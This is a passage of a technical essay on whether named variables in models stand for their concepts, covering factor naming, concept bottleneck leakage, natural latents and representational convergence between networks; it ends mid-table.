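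Denny Borsboom and colleagues objected in 2004 to defining validity by a pattern of correlations. They argued that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A factor named "verbal ability" could therefore have all the expected correlations and still be misnamed, because the scores might depend on something that merely accompanies that ability. Their requirement resembles the causal theories of content and has the same difficulty with rival causes. If verbal ability and years of schooling always rose together, correlations alone wouldn't show which of them the test measures, but an experiment that changed one without the other could.

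Researchers usually name a factor by reading the questions with the largest loadings and looking for a common theme, which checks much less than either view requires. Tuazon and colleagues automate this step. Their program drops small loadings, lists the remaining questions under each factor with a plus or minus sign, and prompts a language model for a label, description and justification. In their example, one factor includes questions such as "I worry about being abandoned" from a questionnaire on romantic relationships. The language model is given the wording of the questions but no information about how people with high scores behave, so its label summarises the content of the questions.

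Five users rated the program and mostly found it easy to use, but nobody tested the labels, which the paper leaves to future work. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) applies factor analysis to language models' scores on many tasks and also has a language model name the factors. It states that the names don't affect the loadings or scores, so a wrong name wouldn't change any quantitative result.

### Language models that name hidden causes

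Two projects from 2026 go further and check proposed names against known answers. *Traceable Latent Variable Discovery Based on Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Du, Zhao et al., 2026) first uses an algorithm to find where a causal graph needs latent variables. Several language models then propose what each latent variable is, based on the names of the variables around it, and search sources such as Wikipedia for supporting evidence.

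| Data | Latent variables | Share named correctly | Best rival system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer screening, 12 observed variables | 6 | 83% | 47% |
| Lung cancer screening, 22 observed variables | 4 | 75% | 55% |
| Pain after surgery | 4 | 80% | 55% |
| Study of multitasking | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| Study of teachers' burnout | 11 | 58% | 56% |

The first three datasets come from a hospital and have no known answers. Du and colleagues had five medical experts assess the system's inferred names and treated their consensus as the truth. This tests whether specialists find a name plausible, which is a weaker test than checking whether the latent variable is what the name claims. On the last two datasets, which come from published studies of psychological constructs, the system's lead over rival systems nearly disappears. This might be because the questions are harder, or because expert approval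 is easier to get than agreement with a fixed answer.

A language model may already have read the answers for public data. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) found that leading models had memorised widely used collections of causal graphs, none of which is in the table. The hospital data had never been online, so models could not have memorised those records, but for the same reason there was no published answer key.

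Zhang and colleagues rely less on plausibility ratings from a language model. Their system, CausalBridge, infers a causal graph from the variables' measurements without using their names. It gives each variable a vector in a space where phrases with similar meanings lie close together. The vectors of the few named variables stay fixed, and the system adjusts the others until similarity between vectors reflects dependence between variables. A language model then turns each adjusted vector into words. In the car recording, the graph placed an unnamed channel between vertical acceleration and pitch rate, and the system correctly named it "longitudinal acceleration". A rival method named both this channel and another unnamed one "pitch rate".

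The researchers hid between 20 and 90 per cent of the names in five questionnaires and three robotics settings. A proposed name counted as correct if it matched the variable's true name better than it matched any other name in the same system. With half the names hidden, CausalBridge was right 2.2 times as often as the best rival on the car's channels. On latent variables, its lead grew from 1.5 to 1.9 times as the share of hidden names rose from 20 to 75 per cent.

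For the car, the true names are reliable because each channel's name is the quantity its sensor measures. For a latent variable behind a questionnaire, the "true name" is whatever the questionnaire's documentation calls it. Matching that name shows that the system names factors as psychologists do, but not that the psychologists were right, which is again a question of construct validity. The scoring rule is also lenient, since a vague name can be closest to the right answer when the alternatives are very different.

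The method also assumes that variables that depend on each other have similar meanings. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints allow more than one solution, and the system chooses among them by favouring vectors close to English phrases. Wentworth's two models, of the garden and of his sleep, show how much the result then depends on the fixed names. Both models have the same graph, the same numbers and a season node at the top. A system that received only the measurements and the name "season" would have to give the remaining nodes the same names in both models, so it would be wrong about at least one. Adding the name "sprinkler" would help, but only someone who knows where the data in that column come from can supply it.

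## Does training a unit on a concept's label make it stand for the concept?

A designer can choose a unit's name first and train the unit to match it, instead of finding a unit and then naming it. During training, annotators supply the correct value for the unit. In use, the network computes that value from the input. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived this design after ordinary networks had become more accurate than earlier versions of it.

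### How a concept bottleneck works

One of their models identifies birds. Building it takes three steps:

1. For each training photograph, collect the species and a yes or no for each of 112 attributes, such as wing colours and beak shapes.
2. Train a network, g, that takes the pixels and produces one score per attribute.
3. Train another network, f, that takes only these scores and predicts which of 200 species the photograph shows.

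Since f never receives the pixels, the attribute scores should fully explain the answer.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training g and f. In independent training, f learns from the annotators' attribute values and receives g's scores only in use. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from its scores. Joint training adjusts both networks at once to lower a combined loss:

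L = L_species(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_attribute(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

Here x is the photograph, y the species, cⱼ the true value of attribute j, and λ the weight on getting the attributes right. In joint training, errors in predicting the species also change g.

They built similar models to grade arthritis from 0 to 3, using about 36,000 knee X-rays and ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs. The X-ray column below gives root mean square error. The ordinary network's attribute error comes from linear probes.

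| Model | X-ray grade | Wrong species | Wrong attributes (birds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The units match their labels well, and training also gives them an assigned function, which the tree units in earlier sections lacked. The designers of a bottleneck decided that a certain unit should indicate red wings, so if it fires at a bird with brown wings, that is an error in the same sense as when Dretske's faulty doorbell rings. But the unit may also indicate things other than red wings.

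### How a score can carry more than its name

Suppose a small model has a single concept unit, "red wings", and has to distinguish four equally common species. After joint training, the unit gives these scores:

| Species | Red wings? | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.9 | 1 |
| B | Yes | 0.8 | 1 |
| C | No | 0.2 | 0 |
| D | No | 0.1 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the unit correctly classifies every bird as red-winged or not. But f can also distinguish A from B, because their scores, 0.9 and 0.8, differ even though both mean "yes". The model therefore identifies all four species, while one given only the true values would be right half the time. If someone replaces the scores with the true values, and f picks the species with the nearest score, it will label every red-winged bird A and every other bird D. Accuracy falls from 100 to 50 per cent, even though the unit's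 yes-or-no answers were already correct.

This extra information is called leakage, and joint training rewards it. With the usual logarithmic loss, moving B's score to 0.9 and C's to 0.1 would lower the average attribute loss by 0.06. But f could then do no better than chance within each pair, which would raise the species loss by 0.69. Leakage therefore gives a lower total loss unless λ is above about 12, and Koh and colleagues used 0.01 for birds and 1 for X-rays. A larger λ isn't a complete solution, because the network could use scores of 0.99 and 0.98 instead, and λ would then have to exceed 130.

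Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, looked for leakage by training X-ray models with only one concept unit each. Predictions from the concept's true value had errors between 0.59 and 0.80. The jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 that the joint model reached with all ten concepts. So a single unit could carry nearly all the information about severity that the full model used, whichever concept it was trained on. The separately trained models had errors much closer to those from the true values, and Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that independent training might be the only way to make these models work as intended.

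However, scores can leak even if g is trained without any information about the final task. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained two units to recognise handwritten fours and fives on a dataset with every four and five removed, so the right answer for both units was always "no". They then trained f to tell from the two scores whether a digit was odd or even. f was right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Each score reflects how far an image lies from a boundary, such as the one between "four" and "not four", and this distance differs from digit to digit.

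Mahinpei and colleagues also tested a model with a missing concept. In their artificial task, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent yes-or-no concepts held, but the model had units for only two of them. Predictions based only on those two concepts' true values can reach an AUC of at most 0.875, where AUC is the chance of ranking a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. The jointly trained model reached 0.999 because its two units also carried information about the third concept.

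Rounding each score to 0 or 1 before passing it on is not always a sufficient remedy. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding reduced accuracy to about 50 per cent, as it should, on artificial tasks whose concepts had no bearing on the answer. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together encode a lot of information about the data.

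### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure how much more a unit's score tells us about the answer than the concept's true value does:

CTL = max(0, [I(score; answer) − I(true value; answer)] / H(answer))

In the four-species example, the score carries 2 bits about the species and the true value carries 1, so the CTL is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. A companion measure does the same for the information that units carry about each other. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead defines leakage as accuracy beyond the best achievable from the true concepts. By that definition, the leakage here would be 50 percentage points.

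Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of models that looked equally good. In one pair, trained on images of simple 3D shapes, both models had perfect accuracy on the concepts and on the task, to three decimal places, so no measure of match based on yes-or-no answers could have distinguished them. When the researchers inserted the true concept values, the first model did as well as an f trained on those values, while the second's accuracy was 67.4 percentage points lower. The models' training differed only in λ, which was 0.1 for the first and 0.01 for the second.

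Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. Leakage decreased as λ rose, but levelled off above zero. Incomplete lists of concepts also caused leakage. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsies. The right treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread. The biopsy concepts don't include spread, so the model may encode it in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also change the information about spread.

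Leakage is difficult to estimate. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found that the stability of their own measure depended on the classifier used to compute it. A low leakage score can also mean that a model doesn't rely on its concept units. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a leakage score (CTL) of 0.002 for one design and between 0.05 and 0.11 for three others, but the design with the low score predicts the answer directly from the image.

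### Does the unit depend on the thing it is named after?

A unit with no leakage could still get the right value from the wrong part of the picture. Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel influences a score. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the map for "leg colour" missed the leg. They warn that saliency methods may not suit bottleneck models. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) adds that differently named units with similar scores often have similar maps, so a map may highlight the right part by coincidence.

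Covering part of the picture is a more direct test. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024), Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues blacked out either the part of the bird that a unit was named after or an unrelated part. The unit's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by an average of 0.113 when the named part was covered and 0.107 when the unrelated part was covered. In one photograph, the model still predicted the tail's colour with the tail hidden.

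The way Koh and colleagues prepared the bird labels probably explains much of this. The original annotations were noisy, so they took a majority vote within each species. If most photographs of crows showed black wings, every crow got the label "black wings". The species therefore determines all 112 labels, and a unit can predict its label perfectly by recognising the species from the bird's head. The label "red wings" also fits "belongs to a species that usually has red wings" better than "has red wings". A young bird of such a species would get the label even if its wings were still brown, so training rewarded the unit for predicting the species' usual wing colour rather than the bird's own.

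*Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) similarly defends these models, arguing that researchers should test them on individually labelled pictures before concluding that they can't use the right features. Raman and colleagues' results on everyday scenes, where the concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons, offer some support. Hiding the named object changed the score by 0.144, compared with 0.095 for an unrelated object. The gap is larger than for birds but still small, perhaps because such objects tend to appear together.

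In another of their examples, the training pictures include cherries but no strawberries, so "red fruit" and "round fruit" may apply to exactly the same pictures. The same problem arises with a tree unit trained without hedges. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, argues more generally that a set of examples does not fully determine a concept's meaning. His article does not cover bottleneck models, but the argument applies to them too, because their training provides only examples.

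Training on more varied examples makes a unit's score depend less on other concepts. Raman and colleagues measured how far the score could differ between pictures that agreed on the unit's concept but differed on others. In artificial pictures of triangles and squares, the largest difference averaged 0.06 across concepts once training included half of the available concept combinations. Deep networks with perfect accuracy on such pictures could still be deliberately manipulated. The researchers optimised only pixels outside the relevant shape and changed a seven-layer network's scores by more than 0.9.

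Koh and colleagues tested a more ordinary change, in the background of the images. They gave each bird species its own type of background in training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified the species in 62.7 per cent of test images, and the bottleneck models in between 48 and 50 per cent. Several species share each attribute, so the attribute units were trained on red wings, for instance, against several backgrounds. Even so, the attribute error was about 7 per cent, roughly twice that in the original experiment. Training on labels had only partly removed the units' dependence on the background.

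### Correcting a unit by hand

The best evidence that these units stand for their concepts is that correcting their scores can make the model's grade more accurate. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken a blemish for a bone spur can change that score, and f then recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing g's scores with the recorded values. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. If f used the bone-spur unit for something unrelated to bone spurs, inserting the true value would be unlikely to help.

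How much it helps to correct a model's concept predictions depends on how the model was trained. Independently trained X-ray models did best once all ten concepts were correct, but they did slightly worse than the others without correction. A joint model with λ at 0.01 got slightly worse when corrected. Bird models also improved, though the gain was large only after several groups of attributes were corrected, and the simulation assumed that the person correcting them never makes mistakes.

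More recent methods try to make correction more reliable. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* penalises unneeded information in the concept scores.

In this 2026 paper, accuracy rose steadily with each group of concepts the researchers corrected. Models that round every score to yes or no eventually reached high accuracy too, but they started far lower and gained little from the first few corrections.

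Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is necessary because real lists of concepts are rarely complete. A model that has to recognise reptiles, for example, will do badly if its list omits "scales". Espinosa Zarlenga considers leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still improves when people correct its concept values. The four-species model could meet both conditions by using a second, unnamed number that is 1 for A and C and 0 for B and D. Correcting "red wings" would leave that number unchanged, so f could still identify every species. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes encouraging benign leakage by training models to do well when all their concepts are set to their true values.

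People will usually correct only a few concepts, though, and Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) show in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that this can make the model's answer worse. They prove that the harm can be arbitrarily large even when a model is arbitrarily close to meeting the proposed conditions for benign leakage. In their experiments, training for the case where every concept is corrected didn't reliably prevent this harm, but adding a penalty whenever a further correction increased the error made it much rarer and smaller.

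Correcting a unit's value can make a model's output worse even when the unit has the right name. Suppose a model adds a score for bone spurs to a score for joint narrowing. It predicts 1 for bone spurs, where the true value is 2, and 2 for joint narrowing, where the true value is 1. The errors cancel, so the total of 3 is correct. Correcting only the bone spurs score raises the total to 4, although both units have the right names and neither leaks.

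A helpful correction is also limited evidence. Inserting the true value bypasses g, so it tests what f does with the unit, not what makes the unit fire. A "tail colour" unit that responds only to the bird's head could still pass the test. The test is therefore more relevant to Millikan's consumer-based account than to Neander's producer-based one.

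## When can two models be shown to share a concept?

Two people who make the same predictions might still divide the world up differently. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this problem famous with the example of a linguist studying an unknown language. The speakers say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The linguist translates it as "rabbit", but the word could also refer to attached rabbit parts, or to brief stages in the life of a rabbit. Whenever one of these is in view, so are the others, so pointing at the animal doesn't show which one the word means. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate "same". Any of the three readings can fit the answers if "same" is translated to suit it.

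The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* calls this argument for the indeterminacy of reference the "argument from below". A second argument, "from above", concludes that the translation of whole sentences is indeterminate too. Both assume that observable behaviour is the only evidence about meaning, and that it can't single out one set of things that a language is about. *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) describes this assumption as fundamental to Quine's view. In 1975 Quine discussed a similar problem for scientific theories that have the same observable consequences.

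A researcher who can read a network's activations has more evidence than Quine's linguist, but still needs a criterion for when two sets of internal variables contain the same concept. Wentworth and Lorell propose one for probabilistic models. They think shared concepts are common in practice, partly because babies learn new words from a handful of examples. Babies couldn't do this if they had to consider every possible meaning, so they must have narrowed down the candidates before hearing the word.

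### Natural latents

The theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models give the same probabilities to every combination of two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each model also has a latent variable, and the two latents may be completely different. When can Alice be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers? She doesn't know which latent Bob uses, so the guarantee has to cover every latent he might have. The answer depends on two conditions:

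- Mediation: the latent Λ accounts for all dependence between the observations. Given its value, they are independent: P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) · P(x₂ | λ).
- Redundancy: each observation is enough to work out the latent by itself. There are functions f₁ and f₂ such that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A latent that both mediates and is redundant is called a natural latent. The theorem assumes that Alice's and Bob's latents both mediate. Alice then has her guarantee if and only if her latent is also redundant.

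Redundancy is enough to ensure that each value of Bob's latent leaves only one possible value for Alice's. If some value of Bob's latent left two, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) could each take both values. But X₁ and X₂ are independent once Bob's latent is fixed, so f₁(X₁) would sometimes have one value while f₂(X₂) had the other, which redundancy rules out.

The converse holds because Bob can use X₁ as his latent. Once X₁ is known, it can't depend on X₂, so mediation holds. If Alice's latent is a function of whatever latent Bob uses, it must therefore be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₂ too, which is the redundancy condition.

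Suppose that two observations, X₁ and X₂, each consist of two coin flips. The first flip, S, is the same in both observations, and the second is separate in each. S can be read off either observation, and the observations are independent once S is known, so S is a natural latent. Bob might use S alone or S together with some of the other flips, but his latent will always determine S. Alice can't be sure that it determines the separate flip in X₁, because Bob could use X₂ as his latent, and X₂ contains no information about that flip.

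Now suppose instead that S is hidden, and that each observation is a copy of S that has a 10 per cent chance of being flipped. S still mediates, since the two errors are independent. But someone who sees one copy remains uncertain about S:

H(S | X₁) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits

If Bob uses X₁ as his latent, he can't work out S, so the exact guarantee fails. Alice can't fix this by choosing another latent. All four combinations of the two copies are possible, so the only exactly redundant latent is a constant, which doesn't explain why the copies agree 82 per cent of the time.

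The theorem also has an approximate version. If mediation fails by at most ε_med bits, and each observation leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about the redundant latent, then the mediating latent leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits. For the noisy copies this limit is 0.94 bits, which is nearly useless because S contains only 1 bit. Grouping observations helps, as Wentworth and Lorell recommend for repeated rolls of a die. The last row below groups nine noisy copies into each observation:

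| What each observation contains | Uncertainty about S after one observation | Limit on the uncertainty after learning Bob's latent |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of S, with separate noise | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| One copy, flipped 10% of the time | 0.47 bits | 0.94 bits |
| Nine copies, each flipped 10% of the time | 0.005 bits | 0.01 bits |

Wentworth and Lorell give a numerical example in which a coin of unknown bias is flipped 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The two batches usually have the same majority, and knowing one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. Knowing the bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

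### Does the theorem apply to trees?

Whether "tree" is a natural latent depends on how the data are divided into observations. One could divide a photograph into left and right halves. If either half is enough to tell whether the photograph shows a tree, "tree" is redundant, and any latent that accounts for all dependence between the halves determines it. But in many photographs the tree stands to one side, so one half may not be enough. If 50 per cent of photographs show trees, and someone who sees only one half of a photograph is wrong 10 per cent of the time whether or not there is a tree, the remaining uncertainty is again 0.47 bits.

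"Tree" also fails to mediate between the halves, because they have the same light, season and camera. A latent that accounts for all their dependence has to include these as well, so a natural latent over the halves, if there is one, would include much more than "tree".

The other option is to divide a collection of trees into sets. Wentworth and Lorell do this for dogs, with 1,000 or 10,000 random dogs in each of two sets. Each set gives a good estimate of the general properties of dogs, and the sets are roughly independent given those properties. The same reasoning for trees gives a latent that contains facts such as how tall trees usually grow and how many have needles. But a tree unit is supposed to track a different variable, whether a particular picture shows a tree. Someone also has to decide which objects belong in the sets, which settles in advance whether plastic trees count.

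Robert Adragna objects that any dataset contains a huge number of natural latents. Three-legged grey dogs, for example, share properties that dogs in general do not, so they have their own natural latent. The objection leaves open which latents we should expect a system to learn. One possible reply is that some latents are natural over far more of the world than others, which would favour "dog" over "three-legged grey dog". It is less clear that this favours "tree" over "woody plant", since there are more woody plants than trees.

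*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (2024) considers what makes a latent in one setting the same as a latent in another, such as why the redness of a marker and the redness of a car are both redness. It proves that if a latent is natural over a mixture of several distributions, and remains natural when their proportions change, it is also approximately natural over each distribution alone. One could try this with a mixture of photographs from parks and forests. The post leaves open how the mathematics connects to redness.

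The assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions is also demanding. An image classifier assigns probabilities to labels, not pictures, so it doesn't make the kind of prediction the theorem is about. Image generators do, at least implicitly, but two generators trained on different photographs will disagree to some extent. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), Wentworth acknowledges a potential weakness in the theorem when predictions agree only approximately.

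For example, suppose Alice is certain that two files of 1,000 random bits are copies of each other. Bob thinks they are unrelated, but gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ that they are copies. About 50 bits of evidence would bring Bob to even odds, which is little compared with the 1,000 bits in each file. Yet Alice's natural latent is the entire content of the file. For Bob, a constant is almost perfectly natural because he expects the files to have nothing in common, and knowing that constant would tell Alice nothing about her latent.

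In the comments on *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, one reader doubted that two agents trained on somewhat different datasets would differ in this way. Another wasn't sure that natural latents should survive small updates. The second doubt seems reasonable, since a short piece of decisive evidence can change which concepts a scientist uses. The example is also extreme for trees, because any two large collections of photographs will include many ordinary trees.

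Even if every assumption holds, the guarantee shows only that "tree" is a function of Bob's latent, which isn't enough to say that Bob has the concept. His latent could be the left half of the photograph, and "tree" would then be a function of it only in the sense that it is a function of the pixels. A successful probe has the same limitation, because it can extract information that the network doesn't use. The conclusion is stronger if Bob's latent is natural too, because each latent is then a function of the other and they carry the same information. Even then, both latents could represent "tree or hedge" rather than "tree".

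The theorem also doesn't provide a name for the shared latent or a way to find it in a network. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents who want to communicate still have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which natural latents. A researcher studying a network would also have to find out which units, if any, carry the latent, using tests like those in earlier sections.

### Do separately trained networks converge?

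The theorem gives conditions under which latents must agree, but it is not evidence that networks meet them. Wentworth had already argued in *Alignment By Default* (2020) that "tree" is a natural abstraction, meaning that it summarises the information about a tree that is relevant far away. An observer on the next hill can't detect the exact positions of a tree's molecules, because noise in the air wipes out their effects. A system with limited capacity that has to predict distant things would therefore benefit from keeping the summary and discarding the molecular details. His evidence was that networks with various designs and training data contain a neuron, channel or direction that responds to trees.

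Wentworth and Lorell also cite a 2024 paper in which Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even when they are trained on different data, with different objectives, or on different media such as images and text.

The main evidence came from 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. Huh's group ran the pictures through vision models and the captions through language models. For each picture, they found the ten others whose activations were most similar in the vision model, then did the same for its caption in the language model. The score, called mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, is the average share of the ten that appear on both lists. It was higher for more capable language models, but the scores are low in absolute terms. *Back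 into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.135 for one pair of models, which means that on average 1.35 of the ten neighbours matched, compared with about 0.1 expected by chance.

#### Chance similarity

Some similarity measures give high scores even to unrelated networks. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs in one network with those in the other. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the CKA score expected by chance rises with the number of activations per layer, relative to the number of inputs. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances to match by luck. More capable models tend to be wider and deeper, so their scores could rise even if their representations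 don't become more alike.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and repeating the analysis many times. They counted only similarity above the level typical of shuffled data. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed at about 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

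Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction can remove a real trend. When it is applied to the best match over all layers, the chance level depends on properties of each model alone. For one family of language models, the correction changed a trend from 0.68 to −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could predict the drop without comparing the models. When they compared fixed middle or final layers, the corrected trend kept its original direction. They therefore leave open whether networks converge on overall distances.

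Similarity between two models can have causes other than chance or a shared model of reality. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that training made language models less similar as measured by CKA, which averaged 0.864 between models with random weights and 0.612 after training. The paper attributes much of the similarity to the models' shared architecture, and what remains after training to both architecture and the statistics of language. This fits the earlier finding that dictionaries trained on random networks can still have features with plausible descriptions.

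#### Coarse and fine agreement

Koepke and colleagues mainly object that the ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 pictures aren't very near. If the collection contains only one other picture of a car, it may be a neighbour in both models because nothing else is closer. With millions of pictures, the nearest neighbour in a vision model might be a car in the same pose, while in a language model it might be a caption about the same make of car. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

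Shi and colleagues point out that some of this fall comes from the measure. Ten neighbours are the closest 1 per cent of 1,024 pictures but the closest 0.00007 per cent of 15 million, so the test is much stricter with the larger collection. Koepke and colleagues' results partly support this, because the overlap stayed stable when they always compared the closest 1 per cent. But two vision models or two language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the stricter test, so the change of scale doesn't explain why the overlap is so much lower between a vision model and a language model.

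Koepke and colleagues also compared how vision and language models rank the distances between ImageNet photographs with long captions. Agreement between the two kinds of model was 51 to 58 per cent of the level between vision models. The researchers conclude that the two kinds share broad categories but arrange the details differently. In their figures, however, agreement on details within a category was about as good as agreement on the categories, relative to what vision models achieve. For the order of pictures within one category, agreement was 77 to 85 per cent of the level between vision models. For the arrangement of the category averages, it was 0.79, which is 84 per cent of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models.

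The trend toward closer matches in more capable models may also have stopped. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that, among recent ones, higher scores on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks no longer went with a closer match to vision models. The trend partly continued on two benchmarks closer to the models' original training.

#### What counts as converging?

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", but adds that there is no consensus about what networks converge to. Part of the disagreement arises because researchers use one word for several relations. Shi and colleagues rank the measures by strength, calling one stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. For example, identical distances guarantee identical neighbours, but models can share the same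 neighbours even when their distances are quite different. The best evidence for the Platonic hypothesis concerns one of the weakest relations, although the hypothesis itself is about the strongest.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proposes that networks converge on relations between inputs rather than distances. Its evidence that models agree beyond local neighbourhoods uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. But this tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the pairs of models that Shi and colleagues examined, these links made up about 88 per cent of the links the two models shared, so the measure mostly repeats the comparison of local neighbourhoods.

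Convergence can also be trivially true. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) warns that nearly any two networks can match on a small enough sample if any linear map counts as a translation. Some direction in a large layer can fit random labels for the same reason.

These measures compare how networks arrange a whole collection of pictures, so they don't test for a particular concept. Two networks that both group leafy things together would score well whether they represent trees or foliage. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) calls this the disjunction problem. It argues that without a criterion for what determines a representation's content, people who rely on the Platonic hypothesis may mistake spurious correlations for genuine representation. It recommends studying what representations do in a task.

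### Borderline trees

In an online discussion of Wentworth's ideas, a commenter predicted that two networks trained on different data, preferably with different architectures, would often differ significantly in how tree-like they rate things that only somewhat resemble trees, such as logs, saplings, petrified trees and sparkly plastic Christmas trees. The test would compare the neuron for "tree" in each network.

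The reason was that only some data can be divided into categories in exactly one way. If data come from several overlapping bell curves, a large enough sample reveals where each curve is. But if the data fill an L shape evenly, they can be described as a tall rectangle with a short one beside its foot, or as a wide rectangle with another on top of its left end. Both descriptions fit perfectly, but the corner belongs to the tall rectangle in the first and the wide one in the second. Borderline trees might similarly fall into different categories under equally good descriptions.

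None of the convergence studies above tested this prediction, but some of their results are relevant to it. Koepke and colleagues cite work from 2023 that found units for similar visual concepts in different vision models, so it should be possible to find pairs of tree units to compare. In their own experiments, six language models given the same captions produced almost the same ranking of distances within a category, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. This suggests that networks can represent fine distinctions similarly, as well as broad ones. For vision models from two different families, the correlation over all distances was about 0.82.

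However, high overall agreement is compatible with the prediction. Suppose a set of 1,000 pictures contains 480 clear trees, 480 clear non-trees and 40 borderline cases. If two units agree on all the clear pictures but only half of the borderline ones, they agree on 98 per cent of the set, and their correlation is about 0.96.

The approximate version of the theorem allows the same disagreement. In the coin example, the limit on the remaining uncertainty was 0.12 bits. Two yes-or-no latents, each equally likely to be yes or no, can stay within that limit while disagreeing on 1.5 per cent of pictures. If 3 per cent of pictures are borderline, all the disagreements could fall among those, and the latents would then agree on only half of them, which is no better than chance. So Wentworth and the commenter could both be right, Wentworth that networks converge on "tree" and the commenter about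 plastic Christmas trees.

A direct test would need both networks that differ only in their random starting weights and networks trained on different data. The researcher would find the unit in each network that best matches clear examples of trees, then rank saplings, logs and plastic trees by how strongly they activate that unit. Comparing ranks is safer than comparing raw activations, because one unit's activations may run higher than another's. If the rankings agreed across networks with the same training data but not across networks with different data, the boundary of "tree" would depend on the data. If the rankings differed even across networks with the same data, the data would not have determined the boundary.

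## Is a labelled node as hard to check as a hidden unit?

In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, Wentworth claims that people are "no more (or less) able to check" whether a node labelled "tree" robustly represents trees than they are for a neuron. His argument has four steps:

1. The computation doesn't use the labels, so a model does the same thing whatever names its nodes have.
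2. Interpreting a model means connecting its internal quantities to things in the world.
3. Labels therefore don't help anyone to interpret a model. To find out what a node represents, a researcher has to ignore its label and work out the meaning again from the rest of the system.
4. Working out what a neuron represents is the same problem, and nobody can solve it any better for nodes than for neurons.

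The computation doesn't use the labels, but a label that proves nothing can still suggest what to test. Some readers also reject his definition of interpretation. Whether nodes and neurons pose the same problem depends on which ones we compare.

### A node and a neuron of the same size

Suppose a city has three yes-or-no records for each planting site: shade in summer, fallen leaves in autumn and blossom in spring. A small Bayes net has a latent node labelled "tree", with a probability of 0.5 before any evidence, and an arrow from it to each sign. Each sign has a probability of 0.9 at sites with a tree and 0.1 at other sites. Every sign that is present multiplies the odds of a tree by 9, and every sign that is absent divides them by 9:

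| Signs present | Probability of a tree |
|---|---|
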